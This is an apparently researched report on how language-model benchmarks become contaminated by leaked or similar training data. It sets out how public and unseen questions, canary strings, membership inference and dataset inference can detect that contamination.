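Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish that data. They looked through 1% of the pretraining text and all of the later training data for semantic duplicates, which are examples that teach a model to solve a test problem without repeating its wording. They found at least one for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The best single filter they tried removed only 6.5% of the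 CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, a routine task that many programmers have coded. The 100% figure therefore reflects how ordinary MBPP's tasks are at least as much as it reflects leakage, and these figures do not show that anyone rewrote test questions.

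Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on exact copies or semantic duplicates of half the questions in a benchmark. They then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. MuSR tests reasoning about short stories, and ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Training material | Half used for training | Other half | Related benchmark |
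|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | +19.7 to +21.5 | +20.0 to +21.9 | 0 to +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic duplicates | −8.9 to +2.3 | −8.5 to −0.1 | −0.8 to +0.6 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

On MuSR, Olmo 3 improved as much on questions it had not trained on as on those it had. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, because the improvement extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to related ones. The evidence that it does not extend to related benchmarks is weaker, because the one related to MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored close to random guessing, and the test could easily have missed a real improvement. MBPP is an exception, since training on its semantic duplicates also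 raised the score on HumanEval.

The training examples also contained step-by-step reasoning by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model. Some of the gain may therefore come from imitating Claude's reasoning, which would help on any question of the same kind.

In a second experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues tried to use a realistic amount of contamination. They estimated from Olmo 3's data that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate a given MBPP problem, and applied that rate to each of 125 MuSR questions. Models of 7 to 9 billion parameters then scored 10 to 11 points higher than clean models on the MuSR questions they had not trained on. But Olmo 3's data contained no natural duplicates of MuSR questions. MuSR material also made up 5% of the training examples in the experiment, and the models went through them ten times. The gain is better read as the effect of heavy contamination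 than as an estimate of the effect of accidental contamination.

Translating test questions is another way to get them past a filter that compares wording. In 2023, Yang and colleagues showed that training on translated or paraphrased test questions could raise scores, according to Kocyigit and Yildirim. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) studied Bloomz, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned by its developers on the translation benchmark FLORES. Bloomz also did moderately well on language pairs it had not trained on, mainly because it had memorised the text in the target language.

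The MuSR result seems to conflict with the MATH experiment, in which rewording a question removed the gain, but the models differ. Schaeffer's could do almost no mathematics and had only memorised text to rely on, while Olmo 3 already solved 66% of MuSR and could learn how its questions work. *CleanScore* (2026) also found gains that spread beyond the planted questions, in one of two model families. It estimates that comparing original and paraphrased questions would miss between half and all of the effect.

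### Older and newer models after the same practice

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) examined what happens when developers train models on tasks similar to a benchmark's without using the test questions. It compared 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, some trained before November 2023 and some after. Around that time, developers began to report adding question-and-answer data to pretraining, or choosing pretraining data by its effect on benchmark scores.

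They modelled a benchmark score A as

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the amount of computation used in pretraining, c is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, and r is the score from random guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead when both use equal pretraining computation. The lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K.

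The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it again, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the newer models' lead disappeared on both benchmarks. The GSM8K result is less precise. The standard error in a related analysis was about 3 points, so a lead of up to 6 points would still fit the data.

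Rankings also changed, by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU. One model moved 21 places on GSM8K.

To test this explanation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned only some of the older models on tasks like those in the benchmark. These models then led the other older models by a margin about as large as the newer models' lead. The lead disappeared once all the models had received the same fine-tuning.

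The researchers also changed the format of MMLU, which normally lists four options and has the model answer with a letter. They removed the options and measured the probability the model assigned to the text of each answer. The newer models' lead disappeared without any fine-tuning. On ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no lead in the usual format but gained one when the researchers turned the questions into lettered multiple choice. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions, but there was no sign that they knew more. Memorised test questions would not explain this pattern.

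There is no similar check on the GSM8K result. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems may well make a model better at mathematics. If so, the newer models led because they were more skilled, and the older models could catch up with the same training.

The adjustment worked less well on some newer benchmarks. The researchers reused the same practice material for these, without adapting it.

| Benchmark | Share of the newer models' lead removed | Significant lead left? |
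|---|---|---|
| MMLU | All | No |
| GSM8K | All | No |
| GPQA | Nearly all | No |
| MuSR | Nearly all | No |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 40% | No |
| MATH Level 5 | 33% | Yes |
| MMLU Pro | 19% | Yes |

MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four options, the newer models' lead after practice fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. So the difference in the number of options explains some of the remaining lead. The rest could be a real advantage.

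The adjustment also takes a lot of computing. Fine-tuning the 56 models took about 10,000 hours on high-end chips, compared with 400 for the tests. An index maker would also need suitable practice material for every benchmark and a way to fine-tune every model, which developers of closed models may not allow.

### Is it legitimate to train for a benchmark?

Many benchmarks come with a public training set that developers are free to use. For example, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) note in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* that the documented training data of OLMo 2 includes GSM8K and a set of competition mathematics problems. Defenders of this practice argue that the material was released for development and that practising a task makes a model better at it.

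Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider training on the test task acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare it to altitude training, which gave some runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers did not ban it, and other athletes took it up. Hardt, who also co-wrote *The Ladder*, still regards benchmarks as fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

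Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge another argument for the practice, that models trained on every common task may be useful even if they cope badly with unfamiliar ones.

The people who ran Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open models, took the opposite view in 2024 and called training on either test data or very similar data contamination. They replaced the leaderboard's benchmarks partly because some newer models had possibly been trained in one of these ways. They thought some scores, especially on GSM8K, had stopped reflecting general performance.

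Training on test questions or similar tasks improved performance on other tasks in some experiments but not in others. Memorising exact copies of MATH problems did not help small models solve changed versions. Training on some MuSR questions improved performance on the rest of MuSR, with no clear benefit elsewhere. Practice with multiple-choice questions from one benchmark helped models on another, mostly by improving their skill with the format. The best evidence that practice builds broader skill comes from programming, where training on MBPP-like exercises raised HumanEval scores by 12 points.

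Whether such training misleads anyone depends on how people use the score, as with writing style on Chatbot Arena. If a company wants a model for tasks much like those in the benchmark, the training makes the model more useful and the score is fair. For readers of a progress index, a gain that stays within one benchmark overstates progress, whatever the developer intended. MuSR scores rose just as much on questions the model had never seen, so a private split would do little to prevent this.

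It is reasonable to argue that public material is there to be used when that material is a training set or a sample published alongside a private test. The argument is much weaker for HLE-Diamond, because anyone can download the questions that determine the score.

Some developers train models on the type of task a benchmark tests but remove copies of its questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 training tasks for command-line agents and compares them with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench, looking for similar meaning as well as matching text. This guards against leaked questions but is not meant to prevent training on the type of task being tested. To help detect that, Spiesberger and colleagues suggest reporting a related benchmark beside each target benchmark. If only the target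 score rises, the improvement is probably narrow.

### How far the results apply to frontier models

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Larger models memorise more from the same text, but they also train on more text, which makes them forget more. Bordt's results suggest that the two effects may roughly cancel when the amount of text grows in proportion to model size, since four copies added about 16 points at both 774 million and 1.6 billion parameters. Many recent models train on far more text for their size, such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which used more than ten times the Chinchilla amount. A few accidental copies early in pretraining therefore probably add little to a frontier model's score.

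Contamination near the end of training is a greater concern because the model has little training left in which to forget it, but experiments may exaggerate the effect. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) note that researchers often train repeatedly on a small, specialised dataset, while developers train on large, varied data only once or a few times. Their realistic version of supervised fine-tuning used 2.15 million examples. The 500 examples that Spiesberger and colleagues added for MuSR would make up 0.02% of that dataset, compared with 5% in their experiment. However, Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that real contamination could be heavier than they measured, because developers now generate large amounts of rephrased training data.

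Frontier models also have less room to improve on many benchmarks. A small model that solves half the questions can gain up to 50 percentage points, but a frontier model that already solves 90% can gain at most 10.

These experiments used short questions and programming exercises, but the Intelligence Index now gives most of its weight to long tasks, such as creating documents or changing software. The MATH results suggest that long solutions are harder to memorise word for word. On a difficult task, though, a model may only need to remember the key idea, and none of these experiments tested that.

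The comparison of older and newer models is also dated, covering only models released up to mid-2024. It shows that differences in training on test-like tasks can account for a lead of 7 or even 19 points between models, but not how much of today's gaps they explain. To apply any of these results to a particular frontier model, an outsider would need to know which test material it trained on, how often and at what stage. Without that information, the best substitute is to test the finished model on new questions, as researchers did with GSM1k, a new set of questions modeled on GSM8K.

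## Comparing scores on public and unseen questions

An evaluator can check for memorisation without seeing the developer's training data by comparing a model's score on a benchmark's public questions with its score on similar questions it cannot have seen. The model should do about equally well on both sets if it has learned the subject, but worse on the unseen questions if it has memorised public answers. The evaluator only needs to be able to ask the model questions, so the method also works on closed models.

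### Three sources of a gap

The two scores almost always differ, and contamination is only one possible reason. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, divided the difference into three parts:

public score − new score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + generalization gap

The adaptivity gap is the extra score a model gets because its developers tuned it to the public questions or trained it on them. The distribution gap arises when the new questions are harder or easier overall than the public ones. The generalization gap comes from chance in which new questions the evaluator drew.

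An evaluator can use the number of questions to calculate how much chance is likely to affect the gap. To distinguish the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap, the evaluator needs results from several models. If the new questions are harder, every model's score should fall, but a model that has memorised the public questions should lose more than others of similar ability. A good measure is therefore the model's gap minus the average gap of models that could not have trained on the public questions, for example because they were released before the questions were published.

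Benchmark makers can keep the distribution gap small by writing all the questions together and splitting them at random into public and unseen sets. A second set written years later is much harder to match to the first.

### How large a gap chance can produce

Suppose a benchmark has 500 public and 500 private questions, equally difficult, and a model solves about 70% of each. If p₁ and p₂ are the two scores and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of questions, the standard error of the difference is

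SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

which comes to √(0.21/500 + 0.21/500) = 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points. A gap is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 5.7 points. But a model with a true gap of exactly 5.7 points would cross that line only half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 8.1 points.

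| Questions in the two sets | Standard error | Gap needed for significance | True gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 and 70 | 7.7 points | 15.2 points | 21.7 points |
| 500 and 500 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 8.1 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| 5,000 and 5,000 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

The first row describes a benchmark the size of Terminal-Bench-Science. If a developer inflated its score on that benchmark by 22 points, adding 3.3 points to its Intelligence Index score, a comparison with 70 new tasks would still fail to detect the inflation one time in five.

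Repeated runs reduce random error in the comparison only a little, because they don't remove the variation that comes from which questions were chosen. Partial credit reduces it more, because scores between 0 and 1 vary less than pass-or-fail scores.

An evaluator who tests 20 models from honest developers at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm. A threshold of about three standard errors, or 9 points with 500 questions in each set, allows for this. False alarms also tend to occur together, because many of the same questions are easy for different models. If the public set happens to contain more of those questions, most models will score higher on it than on the unseen set.

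Subtracting one model's gap from another's removes much of this shared luck. If the two models' results on individual questions correlate at ρ, the difference between their gaps has a standard error of SE × √(2(1 − ρ)). With 500 questions in each set, that is 2.9 points when ρ is 0.5 and 1.8 points when ρ is 0.8.

### GSM1k

In 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, published results on a private test modeled on GSM8K, which had been public for about two and a half years. They had people write about 1,200 new grade-school word problems and matched these to GSM8K's problems by how often people solved them, the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers.

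*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), a paper on a Thai law benchmark, recounts that several model families, including Mistral's models and Microsoft's Phi, did up to 13% worse on the private GSM1k benchmark than on its public counterpart. The frontier models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop. A later version of the GSM1k paper lowered the largest drop to 8 points.

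Either figure is too large to be luck. With about 1,200 questions in one set and 1,319 in the other, a gap of 3.6 points is statistically significant for a model scoring 70%.

The frontier models' results are only limited evidence that the new problems were not much harder, because models near the ceiling lose little when questions get slightly harder. On a logistic scale, a change in difficulty that lowers one model from 60% to 53% lowers another from 95% only to 93.5%. Scores fell across whole model families, regardless of model size. This is better evidence that training data contributed to the drop, because models in one family usually share that data. The drop does not show whether the data contained GSM8K's questions or close imitations of them.

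### MCP-Atlas

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores of 20 recent models on public and unseen questions. The benchmark tests agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside software such as search engines and databases. A typical task requires several tools. The model's final answer is graded against a list of facts, and the model passes if the answer earns at least 75% of the credit.

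The researchers, most of them at Scale AI, split 1,000 tasks at random into two halves. They published one half with its prompts, the required facts and a worked sequence of tool calls, and kept the other half private. All but one of the models scored higher on the public half, and the gaps (public minus private) ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 points.

| Models | Average lead on the public half |
|---|---|
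| OpenAI (six models) | 8.4 points |
| Google (four models) | 5.2 points |
| Anthropic (six models) | 4.8 points |
| Open-source models | 3.8 points |

Each of the six OpenAI models had a gap of at least 7.0 points, which would be statistically significant if it had been the only model tested. Only the largest gaps come near the stricter threshold for 20 models.

Bandi and colleagues treat the gaps as a reason for further checks and warn against reading them as proof of contamination. They suggest that a gap might come from exposure to the public tasks, from the way the tasks were split into halves, or from differences in how each provider's models connect to the test.

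The warning is justified. The provider averages imply an overall lead of about 6 points on the public half. Random splitting would produce a difference that large no more than about one time in 20, so an easier public half is a possible but unlikely explanation. Exposure does not explain every result either. o3 Pro also had a gap of at least 7 points, but OpenAI released it in June 2025, eight months before the MCP-Atlas paper first appeared, so it cannot have memorised the tasks unless they had already leaked.

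The clustering by provider is also weaker evidence than six similar gaps might suggest. OpenAI's average lead is 3.6 points larger than Anthropic's. For a single pair of models whose results have a correlation of 0.5, chance gives a standard error of about 3 points. Averaging over six models reduces this error less than usual, because models from one company tend to succeed on the same tasks. A random split that put more of those tasks in the public half would increase all six gaps together. Scoring the same models on a third set of new tasks would show whether OpenAI's models do worse on unseen tasks or whether this private half happens to be harder for them.

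### Gaps when no model could have seen the questions

Two other benchmarks show how large the gaps can be without contamination. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) describe 820 reasoning problems written at Meta. They scored 22 models in 47 configurations, such as different levels of reasoning effort, before they published 615 of the problems and kept the other 205 private.

GIM uses item response theory, the method behind the ECI, to estimate each configuration's ability in logits. The configurations span about 3 logits. The estimates from the two sets had a correlation of about 0.97, and no configuration had an unusually high public score. The median gap between the two estimates was 0.13 logits, and 5% of the gaps were larger than about 0.45.

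Patel and colleagues present this as a contamination check, but a clean result was certain because no model could have trained on the problems. The figures are more useful as a baseline for later models. The team plans to flag any model whose gap exceeds twice the standard error of the difference, but the figures suggest that this threshold is too low. The leaderboard's 95% margins of about 0.05 logits imply a standard error of about 0.06 for that difference, which puts the threshold at 0.12. About half of the configurations already exceeded it.

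An appendix to the paper describes the gaps as small relative to the standard error, which does not fit these figures. The standard error is probably too small because the formula counts five AI judges' scores for the same answer as separate evidence.

A threshold of 0.45 logits, taken from the clean results, would cause far fewer false alarms, but it would also miss a lot of contamination, because 0.45 logits is a large gain. Several models gained only 0.6 to 0.9 logits when Patel and colleagues raised the models' reasoning effort from low to high.

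The baseline difference between public and private scores is much smaller in NitiBench+. Akarajaradwong and colleagues drew 500 private and 498 public questions in equal proportions from 17 areas of law and scored 13 open-weight models on both. On a scale from 0 to 10, the two scores differed by 0.05 on average and by 0.16 at most. The rankings correlated at 0.97 to 0.99, depending on whether the models answered unaided, with a search tool or with the relevant law provided. Balancing the areas of law, giving partial credit and averaging three answers to each question all help keep the differences small.

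Akarajaradwong and colleagues write that a new model with a much higher public score will have seen the public questions. That inference would be reasonable with such a tight baseline. But having seen the questions isn't necessarily cheating, because they were released as a validation split, which developers normally use to check and tune their models.

### Why the comparisons disagree

| Comparison | Public and unseen questions | Could the models have trained on the public questions? | Result |
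|---|---|---|---|
| GSM1k | 1,319 and about 1,200 | Yes | Drops of up to 8 or 13 points, depending on the version of the paper |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 and 500 | Possibly, for the newest models | Public lead of −0.8 to +9.6 points |
| GIM | 615 and 205 | No | Median gap of 0.13 logits |
| NitiBench+ | 498 and 500 | Very unlikely | Gap of at most 0.16 on a 10-point scale |

Much of the disagreement comes from the age of the public questions. By 2024, GSM8K had spread across the web, and developers had written large amounts of training data in its style. The public questions in GIM and NitiBench+ were new when the researchers scored the models, so the results do not contradict GSM1k's. Repeating both comparisons in a year or two would be more informative.

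For each model, the comparison depends on whether the questions were published before its training ended. The model's release date is only a rough guide to this, because developers often finish collecting pretraining text months before launch but can add newer data late in training. Models released before the questions were published are the safest control group.

The material that benchmark makers publish also affects the risk of contamination. Someone who trains on a bare question still has to find the answer, but MCP-Atlas includes the required facts and a path to them. Its public half is therefore likely to become a more effective source of contamination than a list of prompts.

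Unequal difficulty is the hardest of these problems to rule out when different people wrote the two sets. Even questions that people find equally hard may not be equally hard for models. The best evidence for this comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used to test image recognition. Recht and colleagues built a new test set for it, and models did much worse on the new set. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* repeated the comparison but accepted several correct labels for one photograph. Models still lost 5% to 8% on the new photographs, while two of the human participants lost less than one point. Matching questions by how often people solve them, as the makers of GSM1k did, is therefore sensible but does not guarantee a fair comparison.

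### Contamination that leaves no gap

The comparison fails if a model has seen both sets of questions. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) gives an example from natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The paper examined three models on AfriXNLI, an African-language benchmark based on the older XNLI.

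According to their documentation, two of the models were trained on XNLI's development questions. One of them, mDeBERTa, scored 100% on the English development questions and 89% on the English test questions. In Swahili, the gap was 25 points. The third model, XLM-R-large, scored 99.8% on the English development questions and 100% on the English test questions, so comparing these scores alone would not have revealed contamination. But it scored only 52.3% on languages where the paper reports no contamination. Its training data probably included both the development and the test questions, although its documentation does not specify which questions its developers used.

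NitiBench+ may have a weakness of this kind. Its questions and answers come from court decisions, some of them decades old, and a model may have been trained on those decisions whichever set they ended up in.

Training on the test task can also leave no gap between scores on public and unseen questions, as happened with MuSR. To detect such training, an evaluator needs a different kind of task, not just new questions.

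Rewording public questions takes less work than writing new ones. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) took 100 MMLU questions and replaced direct wording with indirect references. The accuracy of six models fell by 7.0 points on average, and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. The paper links the drop to contamination, since its search for copied text had found more matches in those subjects. But the new versions may also be harder, because the reader has to work out what the question is about. Testing models that had never seen MMLU would help separate the two explanations, though few such models are left.

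### Do rankings outlast scores?

Even if public scores are too high, they may still rank models correctly. The main evidence for this is the ImageNet replication. ImageNet had guided image recognition research for almost a decade, and thousands of researchers had tuned their models against the same photographs, so many expected a large adaptivity gap.

To find out, Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs from the same source and period as the originals, using the same labelling instructions. They then tested models from across a decade of research. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The model that did best on the old photographs fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a model from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance can't explain these drops, because the margin of error with 10,000 photographs is about one point.

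The order of the models hardly changed. A straight line described the relationship well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

Each extra point on the old test corresponded to 1.11 points on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 1.19. If later researchers had mainly been fitting their models to the old photographs, the figure should have been below 1. Recht and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, where the figure was 1.69. They concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder and that adaptivity was an unlikely cause of the lower scores. They could almost reproduce the original ImageNet scores by keeping only the easiest of the photographs they had collected, which supports this conclusion.

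Moritz Hardt, a co-author of *The Ladder*, generalizes from such results in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He argues that scores rarely carry over from one dataset to another but rankings often do, so rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. His example is ImageNot, a set of noisy web images that researchers made as different from ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the leading ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

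Hardt does not extend this confidence to language models. The ImageNot study trained every model design on the same data, and ImageNet researchers also competed mostly on model design. Language model developers choose their own training data, so one may have prepared for a test much more than another. Hardt proposes giving every model the same preparation before testing, as in his study with Dominguez-Olmedo and Dorner.

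He also warns that on some benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, adding weak models can change the order of the strongest ones. This problem does not affect an index with fixed weights, such as the Intelligence Index, because a model's value does not depend on which other models are listed.

Stable rankings would solve only part of the problem for a progress index. If all developers inflated their scores a little more each year, the ranking could stay correct while the index overstated the rate of progress.

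### When only one developer trains on the public questions

Rankings change little when all models gain or lose by similar amounts, but they may change more if one developer trains on the public questions and its competitors do not. Suppose 20 models have the same order on the public and private questions, except that the tenth-best has memorised enough public answers to rank first on the public ones. The rank correlation between the two lists is still 0.93, and with 47 models it would be 0.995. A high correlation over a long list is therefore weak evidence about any single model, and the evaluator has to check each model's gap between public and private scores.

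The ranking of two models reversed in the AfriXNLI results. XLM-R-large beat mDeBERTa by 11 points on the English test questions, which XLM-R-large had probably seen, but trailed it by 2 points on the languages without contamination.

Smaller differences in exposure or luck can reorder models with close scores. On the full MCP-Atlas benchmark, GPT-5.4 ranked seventh with 70.6%, just ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored between 69.5% and 70.3%. If each model had its provider's average gap, GPT-5.4 would fall to tenth place on the private tasks alone. The top and bottom models, at 82.2% and 40.2%, are too far apart for any of the gaps to reverse their order.

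OpenAI has access to material from FrontierMath, one of the benchmarks in the ECI, that other developers lack. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the benchmark's questions. OpenAI has the questions and solutions for all but 50 of these, which Epoch holds back. According to an Epoch statement in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, OpenAI has verbally agreed not to use the material for training.

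Nearly all of FrontierMath is private to developers other than OpenAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists only 10 public problems among the first 300 and 2 among the 50 hardest. For OpenAI's models, the useful comparison is between scores on the 250 questions the company has received and scores on the 50 it has not. Evaluators can check whether those 50 are harder by using other developers' models, which should have seen almost none of either group.

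The design is sound, but it uses too few questions. For a model that solves 70% of them, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of about 7 points, so the comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the true gap is about 20 points. The comparison provides no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but if training on the 250 questions had raised a model's score on them by ten points, it would fail to detect the increase about 70% of the time.

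## Searching a model for traces of test data

Comparing scores on public and unseen questions only works if somebody has written new questions and kept them hidden. An evaluator who has only the public questions can instead look for signs that the model was trained on them. The methods differ mainly in how much access they need.

| Method | Access to the model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
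| Completing a question from memory | Its written output | Similar questions published after training |
| Canary string | Its written output | A string that the benchmark's makers planted in advance |
| Membership inference | The probability of each token | Unseen text of the same kind, to set a threshold |
| Dataset inference | The probability of each token | A large unseen set that closely matches the suspect one |
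| Activation probing | Its internal state, and so its weights | The same |
| Searching the training data | None | The training data |

### Completing a question from memory

The simplest test is to give a model the first part of a benchmark question and see whether it reproduces the rest. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH test set. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing part exactly for 54.6% of the problems, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8%. On a set of problems newer than either model, neither reproduced any. Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after reading only the first 60% of each.

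A model can sometimes guess an ending it has never seen. To measure how often, Anand (2026) ran the test on seven open-weight models in *How Much Is Left Matters* and included 60 recent AIME problems. Half of the problems were newer than all seven models, and the other half were newer than four of them. With 60% of the problem given, no model completed any of the 60 exactly. Many AIME problems end in a short request such as "Find m+n", so with 80% given, the models completed 8.6% of the 60 problems and 6.2% of the newer half. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, since Wu and colleagues used the 60% cut and required an exact match.

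Looser scoring causes more false alarms. Many evaluators accept a continuation that shares most of its words with the original, in the same order. By that standard, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed 31.5% of the MATH-500 problems with eight or fewer words left, but only 5.5% of those with at least 25 words left. To reduce false alarms, Anand counts a completion only if models from other families do badly on the same problem. This cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 22.6% to 11.4%, and no model outside the Qwen2.5 family stayed above 1.6%.

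*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) treats similar results as strong evidence that the newer Qwen3-8B is contaminated, partly because its completions improve as the prompt gets longer. But all seven models Anand audited also improve with longer prompts, since these leave less to guess. Anand found almost no completions specific to the two Qwen3 models in that group. Both are smaller than Qwen3-8B and may memorise less, so it is still unclear whether Qwen3-8B is contaminated.

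The test also misses contamination. DeepSeek built one of the seven models by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had completed more than half of the MATH-500 problems. By Anand's stricter rule, the fine-tuned model completed only 1.6% of them. Nobody has measured whether it kept any advantage on those problems after losing the ability to reproduce them.

### Canary strings

A canary is a long random string that benchmark makers put in their files and ask others to include when quoting the questions. Developers can find and remove every document that contains it. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced the practice in 2022, and many later benchmarks adopted or extended its string. ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU do not have a canary.

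A model that can write out a canary string must have trained on text containing it, because nobody could guess the string. *Reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both reproduce the BIG-bench canary, as GPT-4 and two earlier Claude models did. This is weak evidence that they trained on the tasks, because the string also appears in blog posts about AI evaluation. Dave Orr of Google confirmed that the company does not filter on canaries. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini said Google instead removes text containing benchmark questions, which also catches copies without the string. The post argues that this method is weaker because it can miss discussions of a benchmark that do not quote it. Using both filters would be better than using either alone.

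*AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for discrimination by AI agents, specifies how to check a model's output for its 28-character canary. The evaluator first looks for an exact match, ignoring case and extra spaces. A second pass slides a window of 28 characters along the text and calculates

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn the window into the canary) / 28

so that a copy with one wrong character still scores 0.96. (The divisor is the longer of the two lengths if they differ.)

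The benchmark's makers put the same canary string in the public repository and on every private question. If a model reproduced the string and its developer had never had access to the repository, they would conclude that the private questions had leaked. But an outsider can rarely show that a company training on web pages never had access to the repository. A separate string for each split would show whether the private questions had leaked.

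### Membership inference from token probabilities

Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular text was in the training data. A language model assigns a probability to every token in a text, and training on the text tends to raise those probabilities. One common method, Min-K%, looks only at the tokens that surprised the model most:

score(x) = average of log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) over the k% of tokens with the lowest probability

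A high score means that even the least expected words were not very surprising, which suggests that the text was in the model's training data. But simple or formulaic text also scores high.

Researchers measure such methods by their AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. For WildTrace, Zhang and colleagues post-trained the base version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning. At each stage, they held back 250 examples in each of four subjects and compared them with 250 they had used for training.

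The best of 12 methods, a refinement of Min-K%, had an average AUC of 0.529. It averaged 0.58 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.52 after DPO and 0.49 after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning probably leaves the clearest trace because it directly raises the probability of the words in each training answer. Zhang and colleagues also trained classifiers on the examples' wording, without using the model. The best of these averaged 0.52 to 0.53, about the same as the best membership inference method.

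These examples were ordinary training data, which the model saw at most a few times. A benchmark copied across many websites might be easier to detect.

Earlier studies reported better results partly because they trained on little data. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.80. With 100,000 examples, it fell to 0.50. Subtracting the score that another model gives the same text helped, but the AUC still fell from 0.83 to about 0.73.

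Mismatched comparison sets also inflate the results. In the 10,000-example experiment, comparing coding examples from the training data with unseen examples from other subjects raised the AUC by up to 21%. Zhang and colleagues then compared coding questions with general questions, neither of which the model had trained on, and the AUC still reached 0.908.

WikiMIA, a widely used test of membership inference, is flawed because it compares Wikipedia text from before a model's training cutoff with text written afterwards, and the two sets differ in topic. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) separated them with 86% accuracy using a classifier that did not use the model under test.

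### Dataset inference

A signal too weak to show whether a model has seen a particular question can still be useful across a whole benchmark. Suppose a method has an AUC of 0.58, as in WildTrace after supervised fine-tuning, and its scores for seen and unseen questions follow bell curves of equal width. The two average scores then differ by about 0.29 standard deviations. With 1,000 questions in each set, that gap is more than six times its standard error.

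This is the idea behind dataset inference, which has four steps:

1. Take a suspect set and a second set of the same kind that the model has never seen.
2. Calculate several membership scores for every text in both.
3. Use half the texts to learn which combination of scores best separates the two sets.
4. Test on the other half whether the suspect set still looks more familiar.

The test also detects differences between the two sets that have nothing to do with training. If one set contains slightly easier questions, and this alone produces an AUC of 0.58, the test will indicate contamination with the same confidence as if the model had trained on the suspect set. The second set therefore has to match the suspect set as closely as two random samples from the same pool would match each other.

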